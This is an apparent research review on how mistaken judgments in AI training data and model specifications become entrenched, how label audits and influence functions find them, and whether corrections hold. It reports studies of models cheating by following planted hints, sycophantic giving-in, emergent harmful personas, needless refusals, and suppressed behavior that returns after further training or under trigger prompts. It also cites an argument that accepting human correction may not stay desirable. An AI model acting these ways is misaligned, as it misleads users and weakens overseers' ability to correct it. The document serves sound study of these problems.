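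It isn't clear that keeping GPT-4o was a mistake, let alone one that everyone saw. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's argument that the campaign was evidence of the fault, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But people also campaign to keep things that are good for them. In Wu's data, 37 percent of the posts that gave a reason mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28 percent said that no alternative was equivalent. Such posts could come from people the model had helped or from people it had manipulated, and a developer would need evidence about users' lives to tell which.

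The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights but not its training data or methods, and compared this to handing over the finished dish while keeping the recipe. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model, but it would also lose the power to correct it, just as Anthropic lost the power to correct the labels it published in 2022.

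### Why some stickiness is useful

OpenAI treats the companies that build on its models more gently than it treats ChatGPT's users. GPT-4o will stay in the API for 11 months after leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available API model, so that customers can test a replacement and move their software to it. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and did not explain why. It advises customers to compare how both models respond to the same typical requests. Customers who trained a custom version of GPT-4o will lose that version too. The Supreme Court makes a similar distinction, giving reliance the most weight in cases about property and contracts.

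A stable rule also treats similar requests alike. OpenAI's update to make GPT-6 less flattering applied to people on the free and cheapest plans but not to the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Two people could ask the same question, and one could get a more flattering answer because of the plan they paid for. But a chatbot that wrongly refuses every question about drug doses is also consistent, so this argument supports correcting a mistake for everyone at once more than it supports leaving it alone.

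The best argument for having standards that are hard to change is that it protects good standards against pressure from the powerful. If impartiality is the established practice and an owner or a government demands a biased chatbot, customers can leave, voters can protest, and staff who object can point to a standard that outsiders recognize.

This protection extends to any familiar behavior, good or bad. Forethought expects public knowledge of specifications to protect good standards more than harmful ones, because people defend what they approve of. That is plausible for impartiality, which most people say they want, but less plausible for flattery, which many people enjoy. Forethought also thinks few behaviors are sure to remain good as AI becomes far more capable. It suggests that consistent honesty and impartiality are among them, but that corrigibility, which means accepting correction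 from humans, is not. Complete obedience could be dangerous if a small group gained control of the most powerful systems.

### Is AI guidance easier to change than law?

Mistakes are probably easier to correct in AI guidance than in constitutional law. OpenAI revised its Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026, while the Supreme Court took 58 years to overrule *Plessy*. Developers can also correct mistakes each time they train a new model, which happens often. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and had removed it from ChatGPT by March 11, 2026. No company can decide for the whole industry how AI should behave, whereas a Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution binds every court in the country.

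Frequent revision prevents less lock-in than one might expect from these figures, because most revisions leave most judgments unchanged. The August 2026 revision, for example, dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits. A new training run may also carry over early judgments by reusing old labels and text from earlier models.

Competition helps only if rival companies make different choices. The audit by Ahmed and colleagues gives mixed evidence that they do. Most other companies' models did not share OpenAI's one-sentence style of refusal. But Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's own on OpenAI's Spec as a whole, which suggests that the companies largely agreed about how a chatbot should behave.

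Some of that agreement may come from shared materials. More than 200 models learned from Anthropic's 2022 labels, and OpenAI put its February 2025 specification in the public domain so that other developers could adapt it (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). Companies can also develop the same habit independently. Refusing a harmless request rarely makes the news, while helping with a crime does, so any company that fears bad publicity has a reason to refuse too much. This may explain the needless refusals at both Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2026.

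How hard the habit is to change depends on which of the two explanations is right. If companies copied an early habit, one of them could drop it and show the others that nothing terrible happens. If they all face the same pressure, the first company to change will be blamed when something goes wrong, so the others will have good reason to wait.

Users may also find it hard to leave. Only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about switching to another model or finding another way to keep using GPT-4o. Someone who has spent a year teaching a chatbot about their work would have to start again with another one. A competitor with better judgment will attract fewer customers if switching takes that much work.

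### Defaults for a new use of AI

User habits make a behavior hard to change only once people have encountered it. A company therefore has unusual freedom when it gives its models a new ability, but users may soon get used to its first choice. Forethought calls these "wet cement" moments and urges companies to look for them in advance.

The main example is an AI agent that deals with someone other than its user, such as a shopkeeper or a landlord. Models have behaved inconsistently in this role. When Claude ran a vending machine, it sometimes gave a polite customer an absurdly generous deal and sometimes bargained very hard. Nobody has settled how honest an agent should be with the other side, how far its user may tell it to mislead them, or whether it should give in to threats.

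An AI agent's defaults could be harder to undo than a chatbot's because more people adapt to them. A chatbot's user can complain to the company or change a setting, but a shopkeeper who deals with thousands of agents from different companies can do neither, and will adjust to how agents usually behave. One developer can't easily reverse that adjustment.

Suppose that 30 percent of buyers can't pay more than $80 for an item. An honest agent says this about its buyer only when it is true, while a bluffing agent always says it. If every agent bluffs, a seller who hears the claim should give it a 30 percent chance of being true, the same as before hearing it. Now suppose a developer whose agents handle 10 percent of purchases decides that bluffing was a mistake and makes its agents honest. For every 100 buyers, the honest agents make 3 claims, all true, and the bluffing agents make 90, of which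 27 are true. The chance that a claim is true rises to 30 out of 93, or 32 percent, so sellers have almost no reason to treat anyone differently.

| Share of agents that are honest | Chance that a claim of "no more than $80" is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

If 90 percent of agents had been honest from the start, sellers would have had good reason to believe them, and a few bluffers would have done limited damage. The same developers could therefore end up in either situation, depending on which default they chose first. This mistake would be much easier to correct if sellers could reliably tell which company's agent they were dealing with, because they could then trust the honest ones.

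Companies are already making such choices. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world to its Model Spec. An agent should stay within the scope its user has agreed to, and it should avoid irreversible side effects where possible and disclose them. Seventeen days later, OpenAI let American ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers in a chat and said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. It also published the protocol behind the feature so that other developers could build on it. Neither principle, as OpenAI summarized it, covers what an agent may tell the seller.

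Forethought's argument is a prediction, and OpenAI's experience so far only partly supports it. In October 2026, 13 months after introducing its guidance on side effects, OpenAI changed the guidance and let users override it. This early default for agents was evidently still easy to rewrite. Changing it would have been harder if merchants had built their systems around it, which is why Forethought advises companies to prepare alternatives before a default becomes established.

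## How can a mistaken early judgment be found?

A company can prepare an alternative to a default only if it suspects that the default is wrong, and a mistake in its stored judgments may go unnoticed. It can look for mistakes by picking out stored judgments that look wrong and working out how they affect a model's behavior, or by starting from behavior it dislikes and looking for the judgments behind it, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

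Checking the recorded judgments can catch a mistake before anyone trains on it, but a dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of judgments, and many of the errors do little harm. Working back from a model's behavior finds mistakes that matter, but only after somebody has noticed the behavior and decided it is wrong.

### Checking a label against its neighbors

The training portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, has 160,800 pairs of replies. A developer could ask a strong model to check every label, but that would take 160,800 requests, and many wrong labels look reasonable on their own. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song and colleagues at Google use similar cases to decide which labels deserve a closer look. The audit has four steps:

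1. **Find the neighbors.** The researchers compare the prompts' embeddings to find the 15 closest in meaning to each one.
2. **Measure the shift.** A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the prompt and both replies and gives the probability that the recorded winner is the better one. It does this again after reading one neighbor with its label. The shift is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. If the probability falls from 70 to 35 percent, the shift is ln(0.35 / 0.70), or −0.69.
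3. **Flag.** The researchers average a record's 15 shifts, compare the result with its neighbors' averages, and flag the roughly 5 percent of records with the most extreme results.
4. **Arbitrate.** They pair each flagged record with the neighbor that lowered its probability most. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads both and decides whether either label is clearly wrong.

A label is suspicious if showing the model how workers judged similar cases sharply lowers or raises the probability it gives that label. A sharp drop means the label looked normal until the model had those judgments. When the probability rises sharply, the label usually looked very implausible at first and only somewhat less implausible afterward. Gemini found problems in about 35 percent of the records at each extreme, compared with 11 percent in the middle.

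In one flagged record, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. The worker preferred a reply that suggested trying to drive first as a test over one that recommended a bus or a hired car. In the neighboring record, a user asked for help cheating their way out of a drunk-driving charge, and the worker preferred the refusal.

Song and colleagues used a slightly different procedure for HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people grade single replies from 0 to 4. They flagged top-graded replies that, when shown to the model as examples, made other top-graded replies less probable. They then looked for a similar reply graded below 2. In one pair, both replies answered students who wanted studies about road-reporting systems. Both cited studies that apparently don't exist, but one received a 4 and the other a 1.

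| Dataset | What Gemini judged | Flagged | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Pairs with contradictory grades | 18 of 70 (26%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| HH-RLHF, training portion | Records with a wrong label | 32.4% | 14.9% |
| HH-RLHF, test portion | Records with a wrong label | 31.5% | 18.4% |

In the test portion, Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong among the 450 flagged pairs, counting labels on the neighbors as well as on the flagged records. The researchers collected no new human judgments to check these labels.

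The random comparison also suggests how much the audit misses. If Gemini would mark 14.9 percent of all the training records as faulty, the total would be about 24,000, and the flagged 5 percent contained only 2,750 of them. A developer who repaired only the flagged records would leave most of the errors in place.

To see whether repairs help, Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the original data and on a version in which they had reversed 2,890 labels and deleted another 974 pairs. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the trained model favors the recorded winner. It rose from 68.45 to 68.96 percent on the original test, and by up to 0.6 points on versions of the test without the confirmed errors. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had marked for reversal, training on the best of the cleaned sets raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or five pairs.

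These gains are small, and each came from a single training run. They may be small partly because the model had already learned to disregard many of the bad labels. Late in training on the original data, it favored the recorded winner in only 41 percent of the confirmed errors, compared with 71 percent of ordinary records. The other labels had outweighed the errors, as one would expect if most of the errors were slips.

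The audit also can't check a record that has no close neighbors to compare it with, so the researchers never deleted the 1.5 percent of prompts that were most isolated. This protects rare topics, but it leaves the first judgment on a new kind of question unchecked, and later judges are especially likely to reuse that judgment.

One way to estimate how training on a record would affect a model is to use a prompt. Jiao, Gao and colleagues found in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* that this method can replace estimates that need more computation when choosing training data, under conditions that depend on how similar the data are.

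### Reversing the labels that a model rejects

A simpler audit compares each label with the pattern across the whole dataset. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF, then reversed each label where the model gave a higher score to the reply people had rejected. This changed 25 percent of HH-RLHF, or about 40,000 labels, and 20 percent of a collection of Reddit summaries.

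They then trained one model on the original labels and another on the reversed ones, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with the starting model's. The reversed labels raised the win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 percent on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent on the summaries. The reversals seem to have corrected more labels than they made wrong, at least by the judgment of one AI model.

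The method works if most labels are right. If 90 percent of the workers who saw questions about medicines had preferred an evasive reply, the reward model would learn to score that reply higher, and the procedure would reverse the labels from the other 10 percent. This would make the dataset more consistent but remove the only evidence against the evasive standard.

Xu and colleagues used the reversed labels as the correct answers when they later tested ways to reduce human labeling. GPT-4o or a smaller version of it labeled the data first, a reward model picked out the labels that were probably wrong, and the researchers replaced some of those with human labels. With human labels for 6 percent of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. Without human labels, accuracy was still close to 75 percent after five rounds of self-correction. The models needed outside information to improve,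 but that information was the majority's view of the data, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the majority was right.

### Working back from a behavior

An influence function starts from the other end. It estimates how a model's performance on some chosen examples would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models. They began with a small trusted set of comparisons and scored every training label by its effect on the model's error there:

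influence of a label = −(gradient of the error on the trusted set) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the error on that label)

A gradient lists how fast an error grows as each of the model's weights increases. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive result means that counting the label more heavily in training would make the model worse on the trusted set.

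A simple reward model might have a single weight, the number of points it adds for every hundred words. If a worker picks a long, rambling reply over a short, good one, learning from that label raises the weight. This increases the error on a trusted set of short, good replies, so the label's influence is positive. The influence is smaller if thousands of other labels already constrain the weight.

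Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, after reversing 6.6 percent of the labels so that they favored longer replies. Their trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better reply was also concise. A randomly chosen biased label got a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unbiased one about 80 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for methods based on distance or on the model's uncertainty. Labels that favored flattery were harder to find, scoring higher than unbiased ones 71 percent of the time.

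To look for real errors, people checked the 100 original labels with the most harmful influence and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. Among 100 labels chosen at random, they judged 13 wrong, 69 right and 18 ties.

The trusted set matters more than the formula because it supplies the standard. A set of concise replies exposes a preference for length, but a set chosen by someone who likes long replies would expose a preference for brevity. The trusted set also has to resemble the training data. When the researchers took it from HelpSteer2 instead, the 80 percent figure fell to 62 percent.

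*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes a fault that arose without being planted. During preference training, an open model called OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire compared the model's internal activity on the new answers with its activity on the old ones to find a direction representing the change. It then looked for training pairs in which the difference between the winning and losing replies pointed in that direction.

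In the highest-ranked pairs, the winning reply complied with an objectionable request and the losing reply refused. Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retrained the model, which reduced the behavior by 63 percent. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78 percent but slightly weakened the model's mathematical ability. Twenty models had written the replies, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced the behavior by 84 percent. Because Goodfire retrained the model each time, these results show that the data caused the behavior, which a ranking alone can't show.

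*Concept Influence* (2026) estimates how training examples affect a concept inside the model, since their influence on one test question may reflect its wording more than its meaning. In one experiment, a filter based on this approach selected the "safest" 5 percent of a public dataset. *Concept Influence* reports that a model trained on this portion was as capable as one trained on the whole dataset and behaved less harmfully. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a way to identify training pairs whose main effect is on a feature nobody intended to change. A developer could use a similar method on a worked example like OpenAI's tobacco pair, to see whether the model had learned to help lawful businesses or to leave ethics out of its advice.

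### When no particular example is to blame

The search can fail even if the data did cause the behavior. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried Goodfire's method on OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family. After preference training, the model abandoned correct answers 32 percent of the time when a user objected, up from 12 percent. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs out of about 260,000 did not reduce that rate.

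Blank and colleagues found no example in the training data of the model giving in to a user on a point where it had been right. Only 11 conversations contained a factual correction by the user. The problem came from which models had written the replies. For almost half of the pairs, the developers had used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every winning reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every losing reply. This gives a reliable difference in quality, but the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. A model trained only on those pairs gave in 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when the researchers swapped the winners and losers.

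A reviewer could have read all 260,000 pairs and approved every label, so a record of which model wrote each reply would have been far more useful than checking the labels. Goodfire also got its best result by removing whole sources.

Rosser and Lee describe similar trouble with supervised fine-tuning in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid and presenting both sides of every question. They used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, then removed the top 10 percent and trained again. For almost every habit, this worked no better than removing 10 percent at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model went on saying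 it.

The methods did work when the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. An AI judge picked out 97 percent of the bad examples, and without them the harmful behavior disappeared. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits were already part of an assistant persona the model picked up earlier, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the habits. The researchers used a small, low-compute form of fine-tuning, so a full-scale run might give different results.

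| Behavior | What the researchers removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with some harmful requests | 30,000 of 378,000 preference pairs | 63% less |
| Giving in when a user objects | 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs | No reduction |
| Refusing | 10% of fine-tuning examples | Less than after random removal |
| Validating feelings, giving both sides | 10% of fine-tuning examples | About the same as random removal |

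Refusal was the only habit that responded in Rosser and Lee's experiment, and it is also the habit that Anthropic trained with its 2022 labels. A mistaken judgment about when to refuse may therefore be easier to trace than one about tone or how readily to agree.

Reinforcement learning poses a further problem, because the training examples are answers that the model writes as it learns. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) created a habit with a known cause by giving a small model extra reward for writing a nonsense word, but only in some answers early in training. Standard tracing methods picked out the responsible answers four to five times as often as chance. A simple ranking by how much each training step had changed the model did about as well without considering the habit, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. Attempts to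 separate the responsible answers from others in the same step gave inconsistent results across runs.

Tracing worked slightly better for single words than for whole answers. But anyone tracing a habit in a commercial model should probably include Nautiyal's check, since a method may identify a plausible source only because that training step was large. OpenAI avoided this problem in the goblin case by comparing reward scores directly.

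### Why a consistent mistake gets through

An audit that checks whether judges agree will catch many careless errors but miss a wrong standard that workers applied consistently.

Suppose workers preferred a refusal for 15 of 16 similar questions about drug doses, and one worker preferred a careful answer for the remaining one. That label looks improbable beside its neighbors, so the audit flags it and ignores most of the others. If the arbiter shares the preference for refusals, it will replace the only good label in the group with a bad one.

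An arbiter with a better standard could instead find the neighbor wrong. In the HH-RLHF audit, Gemini did so in 766 of the 3,516 pairs it confirmed as contradictions, judging the flagged record correct. In some of the errors it found, workers had preferred evasive replies to helpful ones. So an audit can expose part of a wrong standard if a few judges departed from it and the arbiter sides with them. If no judge departed from it, nothing brings the records that follow it to the arbiter's attention.

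Using several arbiters helps less than one might hope. Song and colleagues also gave the 450 flagged test pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and all three models, including Gemini, agreed on only 48 percent of them. Gemini found a contradiction in 38 percent of the pairs, Llama in 35 percent and Claude in 25 percent. Three independent judges with those rates would all agree on about 33 percent of pairs by chance.

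Agreement among models isn't proof either, as the researchers acknowledge, because models learn from much of the same text and may learn the same mistake. Three other models rejected the recorded label on 73 to 83 percent of the confirmed errors, compared with about 37 percent of all test pairs. But they also rejected 53 to 61 percent of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, so part of the gap comes from the flagging, which picks out labels that a language model rates as improbable.

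A faulty test set, like a mistaken specification, can lower a corrected model's score. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 pairs follow a mistaken guideline. A model that has unlearned the guideline will be marked wrong on those 50, so it will score five points lower than a model that still follows it, unless it does better on the other 950. Song and colleagues' cleaned training data raised accuracy by about half a point, and a few bad test items could hide a gain of that size.

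### What could expose a wrong standard

The evidence against a wrong standard has to come from someone who doesn't already apply it.

**Fresh judgments** are the most direct way to find a mistaken early judgment. The judges should not see the old verdicts, because they may copy them. They also need different instructions, since new workers given Anthropic's 2022 instructions would probably have preferred the same evasive replies.

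The closest test is a simulation by Min and colleagues. An expert, "Alice", and a non-expert, "Bob", judged replies by the same four qualities, including correctness and length, but weighted them differently. Bob applied his weights without error, so his only mistake was using the wrong weights. Alice labeled 432 pairs and Bob labeled 8,218. The researchers used influence functions to find which of Bob's labels hurt performance on Alice's pairs, and adjusted his weights accordingly. His agreement with her rose by 15.8 percentage points, while two methods based on distance between examples lowered it. About 50 of Alice's judgments were enough for the influence-function method to work. The simulation left out the disagreements that real experts and non-experts would also have about how correct a reply is, and no actual labeler had to change their mind.

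Which labels a developer checks matters as much as how many it checks. If drug questions make up 1 percent of a dataset, a random check of 100 labels will include about one drug question. Twenty fresh judgments on drug questions alone would be much more informative. If ordinary error is about 13 percent, as in Min's random sample, the fresh judges should reject two or three of the 20 labels. The chance of their rejecting ten or more is less than one in 10,000, so that result would point to a problem with the standard.

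**People affected by a decision** know things that a labeler can't see in a pair of replies. A labeler who picks a refusal never learns whether the person who asked about a drug dose found the answer elsewhere. The search for the goblins began after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. But affected people can also approve of a mistake, as the first users of the flattering GPT-4o did. Their reactions are probably more useful some time after the conversation, when they know how the advice turned out. Some affected people never use the system, such as a seller dealing with a buyer's AI agent, so a developer would have to ask them.

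**Records of disagreement** preserve evidence that a single label leaves out. If seven of ten labelers prefer to refuse a question about drug doses and the other three are the only pharmacists, the majority label hides the most important fact, which is that the pharmacists disagreed.

The three-arbiter test gives some evidence that such records are useful, although the judges were models. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, at least two arbiters agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The other models rejected the recorded label in 73 to 83 percent of the 191 cases, 79 to 91 percent of the 118, and 87 to 95 percent of the 38. A developer could repair the unanimous cases first and send the split ones to people. Disagreement can also mean that reasonable people differ on the question, in which case it may be better to reconsider the rule than the labels.

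Courts keep this kind of record as a matter of routine, in dissents such as Justice Jackson's in *Korematsu*.

**Review dates** attached to stored cases or worked examples would require someone to reconsider the judgments in them even if nobody had complained. In the school cases before *Brown*, nothing forced the Supreme Court to re-examine "separate but equal". A review could also be triggered by an event, such as the release of a more capable model or the hundredth time a system retrieves the case.

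Direct evidence about review dates is scarce. In the nearest experiment, Xiong and colleagues tested a rule for deleting stored records that had led to poor results. The rule helped when the reviewer knew the right answers, but it made two agents perform worse when a language model was the judge. The usefulness of a review date therefore depends on how well the reviewer can judge.

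## How can a mistaken judgment be overruled, and does the correction hold?

When the US Supreme Court overrules a precedent, lower courts can read the new opinion and follow it. A developer that overrules a judgment about AI behavior has more to do, because the old judgment may remain in other stored verdicts, in training data and in the weights of models already trained.

### Overruling in each channel

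A stored case is the easiest judgment to withdraw. The developer marks it as overruled, the system stops retrieving it, and the next user can get a different answer without new training. However, other verdicts may depend on it. Suppose a system follows the majority of the 15 most similar cases, and 10 of them are mistaken refusals, made up of one original case and nine to which the developer copied its verdict. Withdrawing the original leaves nine refusals, so the system still refuses. The developer has to rejudge all ten, using judges who haven't seen the old verdict, and can find them only if it recorded where each verdict came from. If an AI agent stored its own answers while following the old case, those need checking too.

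Rewriting a worked example in a model specification takes a few minutes, but getting the change approved takes longer. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. The developer then has to retrain the model and rewrite any test prompts and grading instructions that were based on the old example.

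Deleting an example corrects a model less effectively than reversing it. After deleting a rule, as OpenAI did with style rules in October 2026, a developer has no reason to train against the old habit, so a model may keep that habit by default. To overrule it, the developer needs an example of the opposite behavior.

To correct a mistaken judgment in preference labels, the developer corrects the labels, trains a new reward model on them, and uses that model to retrain the AI system. Replacing the old labels takes fewer new labels than adding to them. Suppose a bad guideline led 100 old labels on some kind of question to favor the right reply only 10 percent of the time, and new labels favor it 90 percent of the time. Adding 100 new labels would raise the overall preference to 50 percent, and reaching 80 percent would take 700. Relabeling the original 100 would raise it to 90 percent. Repairs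 of this kind have so far produced small gains in accuracy.

When a mistaken judgment appears in an earlier model's outputs, a developer can filter that text out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its models' references to goblins, or replace it. Filtering works poorly for an attitude that no particular word reveals. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) supports replacement. In one experiment, a model that had learned harmful behavior from bad training data was trained further. After 107 steps, it gave misaligned answers 2.4 percent of the time if it trained on corrected answers, against 14.9 percent if it trained on generic data. Good answers to other prompts worked as well as corrections of the original bad ones. A developer may therefore be able to correct a behavior without finding the examples that caused it, which is useful because tracing them often fails. The repair was incomplete,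 however, because the model's score on its ordinary task remained more than 10 points below the original model's 85.5.

The fastest correction is an instruction given to the model at the time of use, such as the ones OpenAI wrote to curb GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. It takes almost no effort, and the developer can withdraw it just as quickly. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the instruction gets the old behavior.

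An instruction can also trigger the behavior it forbids. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on examples that contained hidden cues to Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction was supposed to explain the odd answers, so that the model wouldn't adopt the persona generally. The resulting models rarely claimed to be Hitler when used without an instruction, but some did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The setup was unusual, but a developer should test an instruction meant to suppress a behavior on the trained model itself, since its wording may be a cue.

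### Does retraining remove a behavior or cover it?

A retrained model may stop showing a behavior because it has lost the tendency, or because it still has the tendency but has learned a new response that hides it. Both look the same in an ordinary test. The difference shows up under unusual prompts or further training.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied how small models forget during fine-tuning. They trained the models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in several ways, then continued training on text that used only half of those expansions. The missing expansions soon fell from about half of the models' output to almost none. But the models still interpreted these expansions correctly when they appeared in a prompt, and this ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo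 and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model trained on two languages and then on one.

The two processes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Halving it doubled the time needed to change the output but quadrupled the time needed to erase the underlying representation. A short corrective run at a low learning rate will therefore mostly change the model's output. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that no longer refuses a question should still have a concept of refusal, but the means of producing the old behavior remain.

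Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models return to earlier behavior more easily than they leave it. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving a copy of the model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on text written by later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on text from earlier ones produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

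In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but became less safe after the unsafe training. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights, and the researchers did not follow any model through all of its pretraining and alignment.

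According to one theory, further training changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little new training disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. A correction may be the smaller or the larger body of data. If a mistaken attitude runs through the pretraining text, later training could easily undo the effect of a few thousand corrective examples. If the mistake came from a small batch of labels, it should be easier to correct.

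*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of correction. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following wrong hints in the prompt, such as "A senior researcher at MIT has stated that the correct answer is (E)". These hints turned a right answer into the wrong one 26.1 percent of the time in the original model and 70.3 percent after the training.

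They then tried to remove the habit with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with hints and correct reasoning, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right answer. Their own method, PEARL, also started the model partway through answers that the cheating model had written and rewarded it for recovering. Finally, they trained the corrected models further, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems or on 2,000 new examples of cheating.

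| Method of correction | Cheating right after correction | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Every method worked at first, but the habit partly returned, even after training that had nothing to do with cheating. PEARL held up best here, but on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better against the 2,000 cheating examples.

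He and colleagues also corrected a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. For example, it suggested expired medication to a bored user. Supervised fine-tuning cut its rate of harmful answers from 29.5 to 3.8 percent, and PEARL cut it to 1.0 percent. Further training on unrelated data changed these rates little. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8 percent with supervised fine-tuning but stayed below 2 percent with PEARL. So a correction can hold through ordinary further training, but how well it withstands renewed training on the bad data depends heavily on the method.

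These tests checked for the old behavior in fairly predictable situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat replies. Harmful answers to standard questions almost disappeared. But when a system prompt asked the model to write its answer in a code template, as in the original training, harmful answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41 percent. That rate is still low, so the retraining had a large effect.

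Mixing in good examples hid the problem more thoroughly. Dubiński and colleagues trained other copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat replies. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions. With the code template, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave harmful answers 22 percent of the time. Enough good labels may therefore outweigh a bad one on ordinary questions but not on questions that resemble the bad examples.

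Research on unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a model, suggests the same. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning usually counts as successful if the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Models that seem to meet this standard can recover the content after training on harmless text. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that some methods add neurons that block the knowledge from appearing without removing it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a memorized secret out of a model, but a single training step on the secret brought it back. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level of recall. A secret is simpler than an attitude toward medical questions, so these results are only suggestive about mistaken judgments.

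The most reliable correction is to go back to a version of the model from before the mistake and repeat the later training with the mistake removed. OpenAI still had an earlier version when it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o. If the mistake is in the pretraining data, this means training a new model.

If that is too expensive, a developer can at least check whether the correction only suppressed the old tendency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to have fixed a behavior should have to show whether they removed it or only suppressed it. For a mistaken refusal, the developer could ask the corrected model the same question in the style and format of the old training data and see whether the refusal returns. It could then give a copy of the model some unrelated training and ask again. Most of the experiments above deliberately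 trained extreme misbehavior into a model, and none tested an ordinary mistaken judgment that had built up over several model generations.

### Can a model tell which judgment governs?

When a request arrives, a case repository may contain both the old judgment and the new one, and the model has to identify which is still in force.

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether five models could recognize when a precedent had been overruled. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one, and gave the models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. In the first task, the model had to name the case or cases that the decision overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the decision overruled a particular case, and the right answer was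 always yes. In the third, it had to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

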